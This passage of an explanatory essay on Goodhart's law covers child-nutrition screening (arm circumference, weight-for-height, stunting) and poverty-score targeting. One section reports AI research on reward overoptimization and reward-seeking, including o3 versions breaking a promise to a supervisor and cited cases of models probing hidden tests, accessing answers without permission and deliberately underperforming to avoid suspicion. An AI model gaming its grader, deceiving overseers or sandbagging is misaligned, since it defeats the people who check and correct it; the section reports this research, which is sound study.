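That result alone doesn't show that the person is worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any level, however low. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition, given some technical assumptions about how the attributes combine.

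Suppose a clinic divides 100 staff hours a month between growth checks, play sessions and visits to sick children. The month's value is the sum of the logarithms of the hours spent on each activity, so each extra hour on an activity is worth less than the last. The ministry judges the manager only on growth checks.

| Growth checks | Play sessions | Sick-child visits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 45 hours | 45 hours | 9.9 |
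| 34 hours | 33 hours | 33 hours | 10.5 |
| 60 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 10.1 |
| 80 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours | 9.0 |
| 98 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4.6 |

The target does some good at first, because the clinic was doing too few growth checks. A ministry that evaluated the policy then would see a success. The loss comes later, because the clinic keeps following the same target.

Some of the theorem's conditions clearly hold for a children's programme. Every proxy omits something that matters, and a tenth growth check in the same month is worth very little. The omitted things can also get bad enough to outweigh the gains, since a child can die of an untreated illness. But the law and other public services keep some omitted things from getting that bad, for example because a clinic manager can't close the local school.

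The counted and omitted things may not always compete. Staff hours spent on one are unavailable for the other, but children's outcomes often support each other, since a better-fed child may also play and learn more. The theorem rules this out by assuming that giving up some of an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. If letting a child fall behind in learning does not increase her weight, the people running a programme to maximize weight have no reason to let it happen.

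The theorem's least realistic condition seems to be that someone maximizes the number and cares about nothing else. A nurse whose manager judges her on arm measurements will still treat a burn. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes, but ministries revise their targets, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the objective can prevent the loss. So the theorem is more relevant to a manager under pressure to meet a fixed target than to a cut-off that only decides who gets a place.

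### Evidence from trained AI systems

AI researchers can optimize a proxy as hard as they like and see how the goal changes, as long as they can compute the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings. Collecting enough human ratings for the experiment would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with its preferences, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels.

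The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

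Gao and colleagues found formulas that fit these curves well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d),

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far optimization has moved the answers from those of the original model. The constant α reflects how much the early optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly the benefit runs out. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the gains are gone. The researchers derived the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization.

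These results also help distinguish the kinds of failure. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score could never fall, for the same reason that mean need keeps rising in the example with a correlation of 0.6. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from extremal failure, though they did not test this directly. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers, where longer ones tend to be better, might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiment ignores any difference between the gold model and what people want, so it probably understates the problem.

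Some later methods train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a strict definition of overoptimization, in which the true reward must fall as the proxy reward rises. The widening gap in a normally distributed poverty score would not count under that definition.

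Researchers have more recently studied whether training can teach a model to pursue the approval of the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers during training, as a goal in itself. This is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

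The researchers first checked the method on models trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of the four tests. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Training made much less difference when the conflict was between two of these other parties.

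They also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, having learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, having learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before the researchers added any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

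OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. The invented documents may also have affected the models in unintended ways. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase during training was smaller and the evidence was mixed. But a second honesty test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

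In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failure because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy, but current models are. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which a version of Claude Mythos accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

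Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps with almost any task. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, reaches a compatible conclusion with a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If that is right, adding more kinds of tasks won't necessarily fix the problem, even though variety is the usual remedy when a model has learned a narrow trick.

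### How much of this applies to ranking households once

Ranking households once is much weaker optimization than training a model, so the AI results may seem to have little to do with a poverty score.

Ranking households selects less strongly than the model experiments did. Best-of-n sampling gives a rough idea of the difference, because it also selects from what already exists. Selecting the top share p of a population gives a KL divergence of ln(1/p), which is 1.6 for the top 20% and 3.0 for the top 5%. Gao and colleagues took best-of-n to a KL divergence of about 10, which is as selective as choosing one household in 22,000. Reinforcement learning moved the model further, although they warn against using KL to compare different methods. Training can also produce answers that the original model would not normally give, whereas a ranking can only choose among existing households.

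The objection does not affect regressional failure, which requires only a cut-off and an imperfect score. At a correlation of 0.6, it alone leaves out half of the neediest fifth. Rare, large errors matter if the programme is very selective. In the example with 50 faulty records, the errors would barely affect a cash programme for a fifth of households, but an emergency fund for the worst-off 1% would give half of its places to the wrong households.

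Extremal failure still occurs, but in a weaker form, because the ranking doesn't create new kinds of households. The very poorest households are at the edge of the survey data, where a simple formula is least reliable. A flood or a sharp rise in prices can also move many households outside the range the survey covered.

Optimization also happens before anyone scores a household, when statisticians try many combinations of traits and keep the formula that best fits the survey. That formula may fit quirks of the sample. Statisticians call this overfitting, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard it as an instance of Goodhart's law. Testing the formula on households not used to build it shows how much of the fit carries over to other households.

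Causal failure and the neglect of whatever the proxy leaves out depend on what the programme does after the ranking. For example, a ministry could rank households only once but press its clinics every quarter to raise the number of children who pass the recovery threshold, and the clinics could respond by moving staff away from their other work.

The objection is strongest against adversarial failure, but only in the first round. If families don't know how their answers will affect the score, they can't do much to change it. Once the payments start, they can see which of their neighbours qualified and guess why. By the next survey, the ministry is still only ranking households, but thousands of families, along with any brokers or officials who stand to gain, may be optimizing the score by looking for answers that make a household qualify.

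## Using body measurements to decide which children get help

Programmes that treat malnutrition usually choose which children to treat by measuring their bodies. The measurements are cheap, and children with low readings have a higher risk of death or poor development. But arm circumference, weight-for-height and height-for-age respond to different things, so the choice of measure affects which children get help and how early.

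### Taking the measurements

To measure mid-upper arm circumference (MUAC), a health worker wraps a coloured tape around the child's upper arm. The reading depends mainly on how much muscle and fat the arm has. Health workers use the same 115 mm cut-off for children aged 6 to 59 months, although arms get thicker as children grow. Babies therefore fall below it more often than older children, and a four-year-old who falls below it is likely to be in a worse state than a baby who does.

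Weight-for-height takes more work, because staff have to weigh the child, measure her height and look up both numbers in a table. The result shows how thin she is for her height, and staff don't need to know her age. But it also depends on her build, since a child with a narrow trunk weighs less than a stocky child of the same height. Some malnourished children also develop nutritional oedema, swelling caused by retained fluid, and the extra weight can hide how thin they are.

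Height-for-age reflects how well a child has grown over her whole life, so it changes slowly. It also requires her exact age, which families without birth records may not know. Around 18 months, healthy girls grow about a centimetre a month, and the standard deviation of their heights is about 3 cm. Recording a girl as three months older than she is would therefore lower her z-score by about 1. That could be enough to make a child of ordinary height look stunted.

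Even trained research teams make mistakes when measuring children. Schwinger, Golden and colleagues (2019) pooled repeated measurements of 15,060 children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and Nepal in *Severe acute malnutrition and mortality in children in the community*. In 964 cases, about 2%, a child appeared to have become shorter since an earlier visit. In another 1,335, a child appeared to have grown more than 4 cm in three months. Arm measurements rose or fell by more than 2 cm in three months only 321 times, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate than height measurements, because 2 cm is a very large change in a small child's arm.

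Removing the implausible readings barely changed the study's estimates of who was likely to die. Measurement errors matter more when staff are deciding whether one child gets help. The girl who weighs 7.6 kg has a weight-for-height z-score of −2.5. If healthy girls weigh about 0.2 kg more for each extra centimetre, measuring her one centimetre too tall lowers her z-score by about 0.25.

Random errors of a few millimetres also usually bring in more children than they leave out, even if nobody has a reason to misreport, because far more children have arms slightly thicker than 115 mm than slightly thinner. In the data that Schwinger and colleagues pooled, children with arms of 115 to 124 mm contributed 19,216 months of follow-up, compared with 7,275 months from those under 115 mm.

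### Who qualifies under WHO's rules

UNICEF and WHO classify a child aged 6 to 59 months as severely malnourished if she meets any one of the three criteria in the first column.

| | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Arm circumference | Under 115 mm | 115 to 124 mm |
| Weight-for-height z-score | Under −3 | From −3 to just under −2 |
| Nutritional oedema | Present | Absent |

These criteria come from the 2023 guideline, and WHO (2025) still bases its briefing for programme managers on it. During treatment, staff have to monitor a child's progress by her weight, not her arm circumference. Both her arm circumference and her weight-for-height normally have to recover before she leaves, because otherwise she could leave one clinic and qualify for treatment at another on the same day. Staff can make an exception if only one measurement has recovered and they judge that she no longer needs treatment.

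WHO does not recommend special food for every moderately malnourished child. It gives priority to children with particular risk factors, including being under two, having a weight-for-age z-score under −3, or having an arm circumference of 115 to 119 mm. *Applying WHO Prioritization Criteria for Moderate Wasting* (2026) tested these three criteria on 35,685 children in Mali whom clinics had admitted with arm circumferences of 115 to 124 mm, and 95% met at least one. A clinic with food for only half of its moderate cases would still need another way to choose among them.

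Using only the arm criterion would narrow the group. *Assessing WHO prioritisation criteria for children 6–59 months treated for moderate wasting*, which covers West and Central Africa, warns that admitting only the children with thinner arms could exclude many who are still at elevated risk. It found that having an arm circumference of 115–119 mm rather than 120–124 mm did not independently predict death.

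### Two measures, different children

The tape and weight-for-height both measure thinness, but they select mostly different children. In the third of their 2018 papers on severe malnutrition, Grellety and Golden used 1,832 surveys from 48 countries, covering nearly 1.4 million children. Of the 48,697 who were severely malnourished by either measurement, 16.5% met both criteria. Another 44% had a low weight-for-height but an arm circumference of at least 115 mm, and 39.5% had a thin arm but a weight-for-height above the cut-off.

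The children identified as wasted by arm circumference differ predictably in sex and age from those identified by weight-for-height. *Determining an optimal case definition using mid-upper arm circumference* reports on 30,522 children in the Philippines. Arm circumference identified more wasted children among girls and those under two, while weight-for-height identified more among boys and older children. By arm circumference, 1.2% of children were severely wasted, and by weight-for-height, 1.0% were. Since 2.1% were severely wasted by at least one measure, hardly any children were severely wasted by both.

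The disagreement was even greater in two regions of Somalia. *Analysing concordance between MUAC, MUACZ, and WHZ in diagnosing acute malnutrition* found that an arm circumference cut-off of 125 mm missed 94% of the children who were wasted by weight-for-height, including all 24 severe cases. This is an exclusion error of 94% if weight-for-height defines who is in need. If arm circumference defined need instead, weight-for-height could also have a high exclusion error. To find out which children a programme can safely leave out, researchers have to compare both measures with something closer to the goal, such as survival.

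### Which of these children die

Most badly affected countries are expanding programmes that admit children using only an arm-circumference tape and a check for oedema, according to *Improving case-detection of severe wasting among under-five-year-old children in Timor Leste*. The nutrition researcher André Briend and his co-authors have argued for this approach. According to their critics Grellety and Golden, Briend's group argues that children with a low weight-for-height but a thicker arm are relatively healthy and may simply have long legs. By this account, the group also argues that arm circumference predicts death better across whole populations, so measuring weight and height diverts resources from wider use of the tape.

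In *Severely malnourished children with a low weight-for-height have a higher mortality*, Grellety and Golden (2018) tested the claim about health using records of 76,887 severely malnourished children treated in 18 African countries, of whom 3,588 died. They separated the children who met only one criterion from those who met both. The table gives the death rates for children without oedema.

| Where staff treated the child | Thin arm only | Low weight-for-height only | Both |
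|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient centre | 2.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Outpatient programme | 1.2% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Supplementary feeding centre | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| All | 0.8% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

Overall, children with only a low weight-for-height died about two and a half times as often as those with only a thin arm. But among all the children with thin arms, 4.3% died, compared with 4.1% of all those with a low weight-for-height. The comparison reverses because children who met both criteria are in both groups. They had by far the highest death rate, and they made up 85% of the thin-arm group but only 71% of the low-weight group. Grellety and Golden call this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a comparison that holds within them. They argue that the mistake of comparing these overlapping groups also undermines earlier studies that favoured the tape.

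Their own overall comparison has a similar weakness. Of the children with only a thin arm, 79% were at supplementary feeding centres, compared with 35% of those with only a low weight-for-height. These centres treated the mildest cases, and few children died there, so part of the overall difference in death rates comes from where staff treated the children. Within the supplementary centres, the two groups had almost the same death rate. The outpatient death rate for children with only a thin arm is based on only nine deaths.

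Grellety and Golden also compared children within the same region and type of programme. Among children without oedema, those with only a low weight-for-height had 1.37 times the odds of death of those with only a thin arm (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.90). In East Africa, children with only a thin arm had the higher odds, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results make it hard to believe that children with only a low weight-for-height are healthy, but they are weaker evidence that these children are in more danger than those with only a thin arm.

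The results differ for children with oedema. Among them, 7.1% of those with a thin arm but not a low weight-for-height died, compared with 15.5% of those with a low weight-for-height but not a thin arm. Grellety and Golden therefore recommend weighing and measuring every child with oedema, and starting treatment in hospital if the child's weight-for-height is below −3.

Grellety and Golden (2018), in *Severely malnourished children with a low weight-for-height have similar mortality*, reviewed 21 datasets from other research. They found no difference in the risk of death between children who had only a low weight-for-height and those who had only a low mid-upper-arm circumference. Most of the datasets had serious faults, such as too few deaths, outdated growth standards, or no separate figures for children who met both criteria.

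All the children in the 18-country study were receiving treatment, which may have changed who survived. Schwinger and colleagues instead followed children living at home, outside any nutrition programme, between 1983 and 1992, and recorded 749 deaths. At a given age, children with only a thin arm died at 2.84 times the rate of those who met neither severe criterion. The rate was 2.77 times as high for children with only a low weight-for-height, and 6.12 times as high for those with both. The first two results are close, but the second is imprecise because only 17 children in that group died, and its confidence interval runs from 1.82 to 4.23.

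Of the 749 children in this study who died, 615 (82%) had met neither severe criterion at their last measurement. Even a perfect programme for severe malnutrition would therefore have reached fewer than one in five of the children who died. Children who met neither criterion were less likely to die, but there were far more of them. Some died of infections or injuries that feeding might not have prevented.

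*Diagnostic criteria for severe acute malnutrition and fatal outcomes in children* (Grellety, Simons and colleagues, 2025), the newest large study, covers 12,771 children admitted to two hospitals in north-western Nigeria in 2022. Of the children with only a thin arm, 2.9% died, compared with 6.4% of those with only a low weight-for-height and 8.2% of those with both. After adjustment for age, sex, complications and other illnesses, children with only a low weight-for-height had 1.93 times the hazard of death of those with only a thin arm.

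Some of that difference may reflect how children reached hospital. Community health workers in the area looked for arms under 120 mm, so they would have missed a child with a thicker arm and a low weight-for-height, who might have arrived only when she was already very ill. The adjustment can't fully correct for this, because the records show only roughly how ill each child was. Grellety or Golden co-wrote every one of these mortality studies, so the studies are not independent confirmation by several teams.

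### Deaths among children whom a tape-only rule would leave out

A programme's exclusion error depends on how many children meet each criterion as well as on how often they die. Grellety and Golden calculate the share of deaths from severe malnutrition that would occur among children ineligible under a tape-only rule as

share missed = (W × w) ÷ (M × m + W × w + B × b).

M, W and B are the shares of severely malnourished children who have only a thin arm, only a low weight-for-height, and both, respectively. The lowercase letters are the death rates of these groups. For their global estimate, Grellety and Golden assumed that children who met only one criterion died at the same rate whichever one it was, and that children who met both died at twice that rate.

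The first two rows of the table use this method. The last row uses the deaths that Schwinger and colleagues recorded, with shares of measurements instead of shares of children.

| Population | Thin arm only | Low weight-for-height only | Both | Deaths missed by a tape-only rule | Deaths missed by a weight-for-height-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 countries | 39.5% | 44.0% | 16.5% | 38% | 34% |
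| India | 15.5% | 61.6% | 22.9% | 50% | 13% |
| DR Congo, Senegal and Nepal | 67% | 13% | 20% | 13% | 42% |

Globally, this comes to about 309,000 of 817,000 deaths a year. The percentage doesn't depend much on the assumed death rates. In their review of earlier research, Grellety and Golden estimated relative risks of 1 for a thin arm, 1.14 for a low weight-for-height and 2.70 for both, which would give 37%. The percentage depends far more on what proportion of the children have a thin arm, a low weight-for-height or both. A tape-only rule would miss more than 80% of the deaths in Senegal but only about 13% in Mozambique.

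Adding weight-for-height to the admission rule would not prevent all 309,000 deaths. Some of the children would die despite treatment, and some would never reach a clinic. Others would qualify later without the change, because a thin child who keeps losing weight may eventually have an arm circumference under 115 mm. But Grellety and Golden think the total is too low, because it is based on how many children are malnourished at one time and doesn't count everyone who becomes malnourished during the year.

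### The case for using only the tape

The case for the tape is strongest where few families can reach a clinic. A tape costs little, takes seconds to use and fits in a pocket. Parents can also use it at home. Grellety and Golden cite a trial in rural Niger in which mothers screened children no worse than community health workers did. According to UNICEF and WHO, WHO has no recommendation for or against screening by families, because the experts who wrote the guideline did not examine how well such screening works.

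Suppose a district has 1,000 severely malnourished children, in the global proportions. The tape can identify the 560 with thin arms. If families and volunteers measure 80% of all children, they will find 448. A team with scales and height boards could identify all 1,000, but if it measures only 40% of children, it will find 400. The tape finds more children whenever the team's coverage is less than 56% of the tape's. With India's proportions the figure is 38%, so weighing and measuring is worth more there.

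The Nigerian programme supports this argument, even though its hospital data count against using the tape alone. Grellety and colleagues report that volunteers used the tape to find children before most became seriously ill, and that only 1.5% of 77,244 patients died across hospitals and outpatient clinics combined. The programme had no comparison group without tape screening, so the low death rate may also have other causes.

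The coverage argument is strongest for screening in villages. A clinic that already owns a scale and a height board loses little by using them for every young child, as WHO advises. Grellety and Golden want both measures in every health facility and call tape-only programmes unethical where staff could also measure weight-for-height. They accept such programmes at the start of an emergency that has overwhelmed health services. Much of the practical disagreement is over whether clinics should stop measuring weight-for-height once the tape is standard.

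Some researchers are testing ways to find more of the missed children without measuring height, either by raising the arm cut-off or by adding weight-for-age. *Potential consequences of expanded MUAC-only programs on targeting of acutely malnourished children* found that programmes with a raised cut-off would still exclude or undertreat many children. The proportions were highest in some of the countries with the most malnourished children, such as India and Bangladesh, and in crises such as those in South Sudan and Somalia.

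A higher cut-off also selects more children who are not wasted by weight-for-height, and the resulting inclusion error depends on how common wasting is. This matters for supplementary feeding in Ethiopia, where wasting affects 21% of children in the Somali region and 2% in Addis Ababa, according to a 2019 survey cited in *Improving case-detection of wasting among under-five-year-old children in Ethiopia*. Suppose that a tape-measure cut-off selected 60% of the wasted children and 10% of the others in both places. About 39% of the children selected in the Somali region would not be wasted, compared with about 89% in Addis Ababa.

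| Per 1,000 children | Wasted, selected | Wasted, left out | Not wasted, selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali region | 126 | 84 | 79 | 40% | 39% |
| Addis Ababa | 12 | 8 | 98 | 40% | 89% |

The rule is equally accurate in both locations, but in Addis Ababa nearly nine out of ten of the children it selects would not be wasted by weight-for-height. Some of these children would still have thin arms and a raised risk of death, so counting them all as errors overstates how much help is misdirected.

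### Is stunting a cause or a marker?

Governments and donors often judge nutrition programmes by stunting. In 2012 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, set a target of cutting the number of stunted children by 40% by 2025. Stunted children tend to do worse at school and earn less as adults. Leroy and Frongillo (2019) argue in *What Does Stunting Really Mean?* that poor growth is a marker of bad conditions, and that the conditions are the main cause of harm to development. In their view, making children taller would do little by itself to improve their lives.

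Poor diets, repeated infections and inadequate care can slow both a child's growth and her learning. Height and learning will then be correlated even if neither affects the other. Leroy and Frongillo considered two ways short stature itself might slow development. A smaller child might move around less and so explore less, but motor development seems to depend on balance, strength and the maturing of the nerves rather than on body length. Adults might also expect less of a short child and stimulate her less, but Leroy and Frongillo think this is unlikely to matter much where most children are short.

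They are also sceptical that height raises earnings. In richer countries, the advantage seems to come from being taller than other people, so making everyone taller would not give anyone an advantage. A long-running study in Guatemala separated the effects of physical and intellectual capacities and found that only intellectual capacities raised annual income, even though most participants worked in agriculture. The biological explanations for chronic disease involve changes in organs, genes and cells, not short stature itself.

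Leroy and Frongillo make two exceptions, both to do with childbirth. A girl who grows poorly tends to become a shorter woman with a smaller pelvis, which makes obstructed labour more likely. Obstructed labour causes about 10,000 maternal deaths a year, though nobody knows how many of these result from poor growth in childhood. Short mothers are also more likely to have babies who are small for the length of the pregnancy. If no babies were born small because of their mothers' short stature, an estimated 97,200 fewer newborns would die each year, a reduction of 3.6%.

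Kathleen Beegle and Emanuela Galasso replied in the World Bank's *What does stunting really mean?*, citing a study by the economists Attanasio, Meghir and Nix of Indian children at ages 1, 5, 8 and 12. The study's statistical model treated height, weight and reported health as imperfect measures of a child's underlying health. Better health early in life strongly improved later cognitive development. This effect had disappeared by age 12, but children kept the cognitive gains they had already made.

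This finding is a good reason to invest in young children's health, but it is compatible with most of Leroy and Frongillo's argument. In the model, health affects learning, and height is one sign of health, so we wouldn't expect a treatment that made children taller but no healthier to help them learn. The finding also depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody randomly assigned children to better or worse health.

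Beegle and Galasso also defend height on practical grounds. Surveys already record it, and it is comparable across countries. At the time, researchers were still developing tests of early development that were comparable in the same way. WHO has since released one, the Global Scales for Early Development, which weakens the case for using height to judge programmes. Height remains useful for comparing places. If children in one district are much shorter than children of the same age in another, something is probably wrong in the first district.

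The distinction between marker and cause affects where a programme that tries to maximize height spends its money. Leroy and Frongillo cite an estimate that activities such as play and talking with children improve cognition four to five times as much as nutrition programmes do. If a ministry could fund either kind of programme for the same children at the same cost, and chose between them by height, it would pick nutrition and give up at least three-quarters of the possible cognitive gain. It might also cut breastfeeding support or vitamin A supplements, which save lives without making children taller.

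Counting stunted children is also a problem because the −2 cut-off has no biological basis. In Burundi, researchers classed 65% of children aged 24 to 42 months as stunted, but the whole distribution of heights had shifted downwards, so most of the other children had probably grown less than they could have. A programme that counts cases averted gets no credit for raising a child's z-score from −3.5 to −2.5, because the child still counts as stunted, so it has a reason to concentrate on children just below −2.

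Leroy and Frongillo recommend that programmes choose outcomes such as diet, health and child development, and treat height as a secondary measure. A nutrition programme can then count as a success even if children grow no taller. Campaigns in Vietnam and Bangladesh, for example, improved how families fed young children without affecting the children's height.

### Helping children before they are malnourished

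Under a rule that gives help only after a child has a low body measurement, such as low weight, the child has already been through some of what the programme was meant to prevent. A trial in rural Haiti compared this kind of rule with one based only on age.

*Prevention or Cure?* (Menon, Ruel and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial of two rules for deciding which children could join a food program. Researchers and the charity World Vision grouped communities into 20 clusters, matched the clusters in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to each rule. Under the "recuperative" rule, children under five could join once they were underweight, and stayed for nine months. Under the "preventive" rule, every child aged 6 to 23 months could join and stay until the age of two. Under both rules, families received the same monthly food ration, mothers attended sessions on feeding and care, and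 pregnant and breastfeeding women were eligible.

The researchers surveyed about 1,500 children aged 12 to 41 months in 2002, and a new sample of about the same size in 2005.

| Condition in 2005 | Preventive communities | Recuperative communities |
|---|---|---|
| Stunted | 33.9% | 38.2% |
| Underweight | 14.8% | 20.8% |
| Wasted | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The differences are about 4, 6 and 4 percentage points. *Age-based preventive targeting of food assistance and behaviour change and communication* (2008), which reports the trial in *The Lancet*, found that average z-scores for weight-for-age and weight-for-height were both 0.24 higher in the preventive communities. The 0.14 difference in height-for-age was less certain (p = 0.07). Haiti went through a political and economic crisis during the trial. Underweight rose from 17.8% to 20.8% in the recuperative communities and fell by 2.9 percentage points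 in the preventive ones.

The age rule also reached more of the children it was meant for. At the final survey, about 75% of eligible children in the preventive communities were receiving food, compared with 29% of underweight children in the recuperative communities. Parents there had to bring a child to be weighed to find out whether she qualified, and the researchers think families found this rule harder to understand. Only 57% of the children enrolled in the recuperative communities were underweight at the time of the survey, but some of the rest may have recovered during their nine months in the programme.

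The communities that used the age rule ended up with less malnutrition, even though roughly four in five places would have gone to children who were not underweight, since fewer than a fifth were underweight at the start. A programme meant to prevent harm has to consider the risk of becoming malnourished later, not only current malnutrition, and a child's current weight doesn't show all of that risk. Age was a useful proxy because growth most often falters before age two and children that young respond best to extra food.

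The trial doesn't isolate the effect of acting early. Children in the preventive communities could receive food for twice as long, and more of them took part. Children exposed for the whole period from 6 to 23 months benefited most, but that could be due to either starting early or being supported for longer. The trial also had no group without a programme, so it measured only how much better one rule did than the other.

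Cost is the main argument for waiting. The preventive programme, which used the age rule, had lower direct costs per month of participation ($15 against $21), and food and supplies added $12 in both programmes. But it cost much more in total because many more children took part, and for much longer. Menon and colleagues suggest that programmes could save money by narrowing the age range, shortening participation or reducing the ration, but they warn that someone should first test whether these changes would preserve the benefits.

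The preventive programme also admitted children aged two or older if their weight-for-age z-score was below −3. A programme can use age to reach children before they are harmed and body measurements to find those who still need treatment. If it can't afford to do both in full, its planners need to know whether nine months of food would do more good before a child is underweight than afterwards, which the Haiti trial did not test.

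## Using a poverty score to find children in need

Governments that pay cash to help children usually look for poor households instead of measuring the children. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries do this with a poverty score called a proxy means test (PMT). For a PMT to reach children in need, the score has to pick out the poor households, and the children in need have to live in them. Each condition fails for many children, and the reasons are largely separate.

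### Building the score

The consumption survey behind a PMT is slow. One from Togo, used in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022), took about three hours per household and covered more than 200 kinds of spending. The traits in the formula have to be much quicker to check, which limits what they can reveal. Brown and colleagues point out that a form may record that two families each own a fridge, even if one fridge is thirty years older than the other. The formula also can't adjust for each village, because the survey covers only a sample of villages.

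With the weights from the regression filled in, a much simplified formula might be

log consumption = 1.0 − 0.10 × (household members) + 0.30 × (owns a phone) + 0.25 × (cement floor) + 0.05 × (years the head spent at school),

with consumption in dollars per person per day. A family of six with a phone, an earth floor and a head who had two years of school gets 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.8, and e^0.8 is about $2.23. If the harvest fails or the father becomes too ill to work, the family may have much less than that, but the formula still gives $2.23.

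After scoring every household they can reach, officials can set the cut-off in two ways. They can use a fixed line, selecting every household with predicted consumption below a set amount, however many there are, or a fixed share, such as the 20% of households with the lowest predictions. The same formula can have very different error rates under the two methods.

### Why the poorest look better off than they are

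A regression predicts the average consumption of households with the same traits. Some families with an earth floor and one phone consume more than that average and some consume less, for reasons the form doesn't cover. The very poorest households are mostly ones that consume less than others with the same traits, so the formula overestimates their consumption. It underestimates the consumption of the richest for the opposite reason.

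The size of the error depends on R², the share of the variation in log consumption that the traits explain. Measure each household's log consumption in standard deviations from the mean. If it follows a normal distribution and so do the errors, then

average prediction = R² × actual position.

With an R² of 0.5, which is about typical for a proxy means test (PMT), the formula predicts on average that households two standard deviations below the mean are only one below. Its predictions are still correct on average for households that share a score, so those predicted to be one standard deviation below the mean do average one below. But the formula overestimates how well off the poorest households are.

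Suppose 20% of households are poor, which puts the poverty line 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The predictions vary less than actual consumption, with a standard deviation of √0.5 = 0.71, so only about 12% of predictions fall below the line. The table shows a household's chance of selection under each kind of cut-off.

| Actual position | Average prediction | Chance of selection, fixed line | Chance of selection, lowest 20% of scores |
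|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.5 | 91% | 96% |
| −2 | −1 | 62% | 79% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 25% | 42% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 12% |

The fixed line misses about 61% of the poor. Taking the lowest 20% of scores misses about 43%, simply because it selects more households.

### What happened in nine African countries

PMTs do worse on real data than a normal curve would suggest. In the 2016 working-paper version of their study, Brown and colleagues built PMTs from household surveys in nine African countries, using traits such as the toilet, the roof, the cooking fuel and the education of the household head. R² averaged 0.53, ranging from 0.32 in Ethiopia to 0.64 in Burkina Faso. With a fixed poverty line that put 20% of people in poverty, the formulas classed only 8% as poor. In Mali the formula classed one household out of 3,212 as poor, and that household was not poor. Across the nine countries, predicted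 consumption for the poorest fifth was roughly 50% to 100% above actual consumption.

The table gives average errors when the poorest 20% count as poor. Its last two rows use a different method, poverty-quantile regression.

| Method | Share selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, fixed line | 8% | 81% | 48% |
| Ordinary regression, lowest 20% of scores | 20% | 51% | 51% |
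| Quantile regression, fixed line | about 40% | 19% | 62% |
| Quantile regression, lowest 20% of scores | 20% | 51% | 51% |

Ordinary regression with a fixed line selects a family if roughly half or more of the families with its traits are poor. Quantile regression set at the 20% mark selects it if at least a fifth of them are. That cuts exclusion error from 81% to 19%, but only by selecting about five times as many households. When both methods select the same number of families, they make the same number of mistakes. A programme that switches to quantile regression is therefore deciding that missing a poor family is worse than paying one that isn't poor, but it learns nothing new about who is poor.

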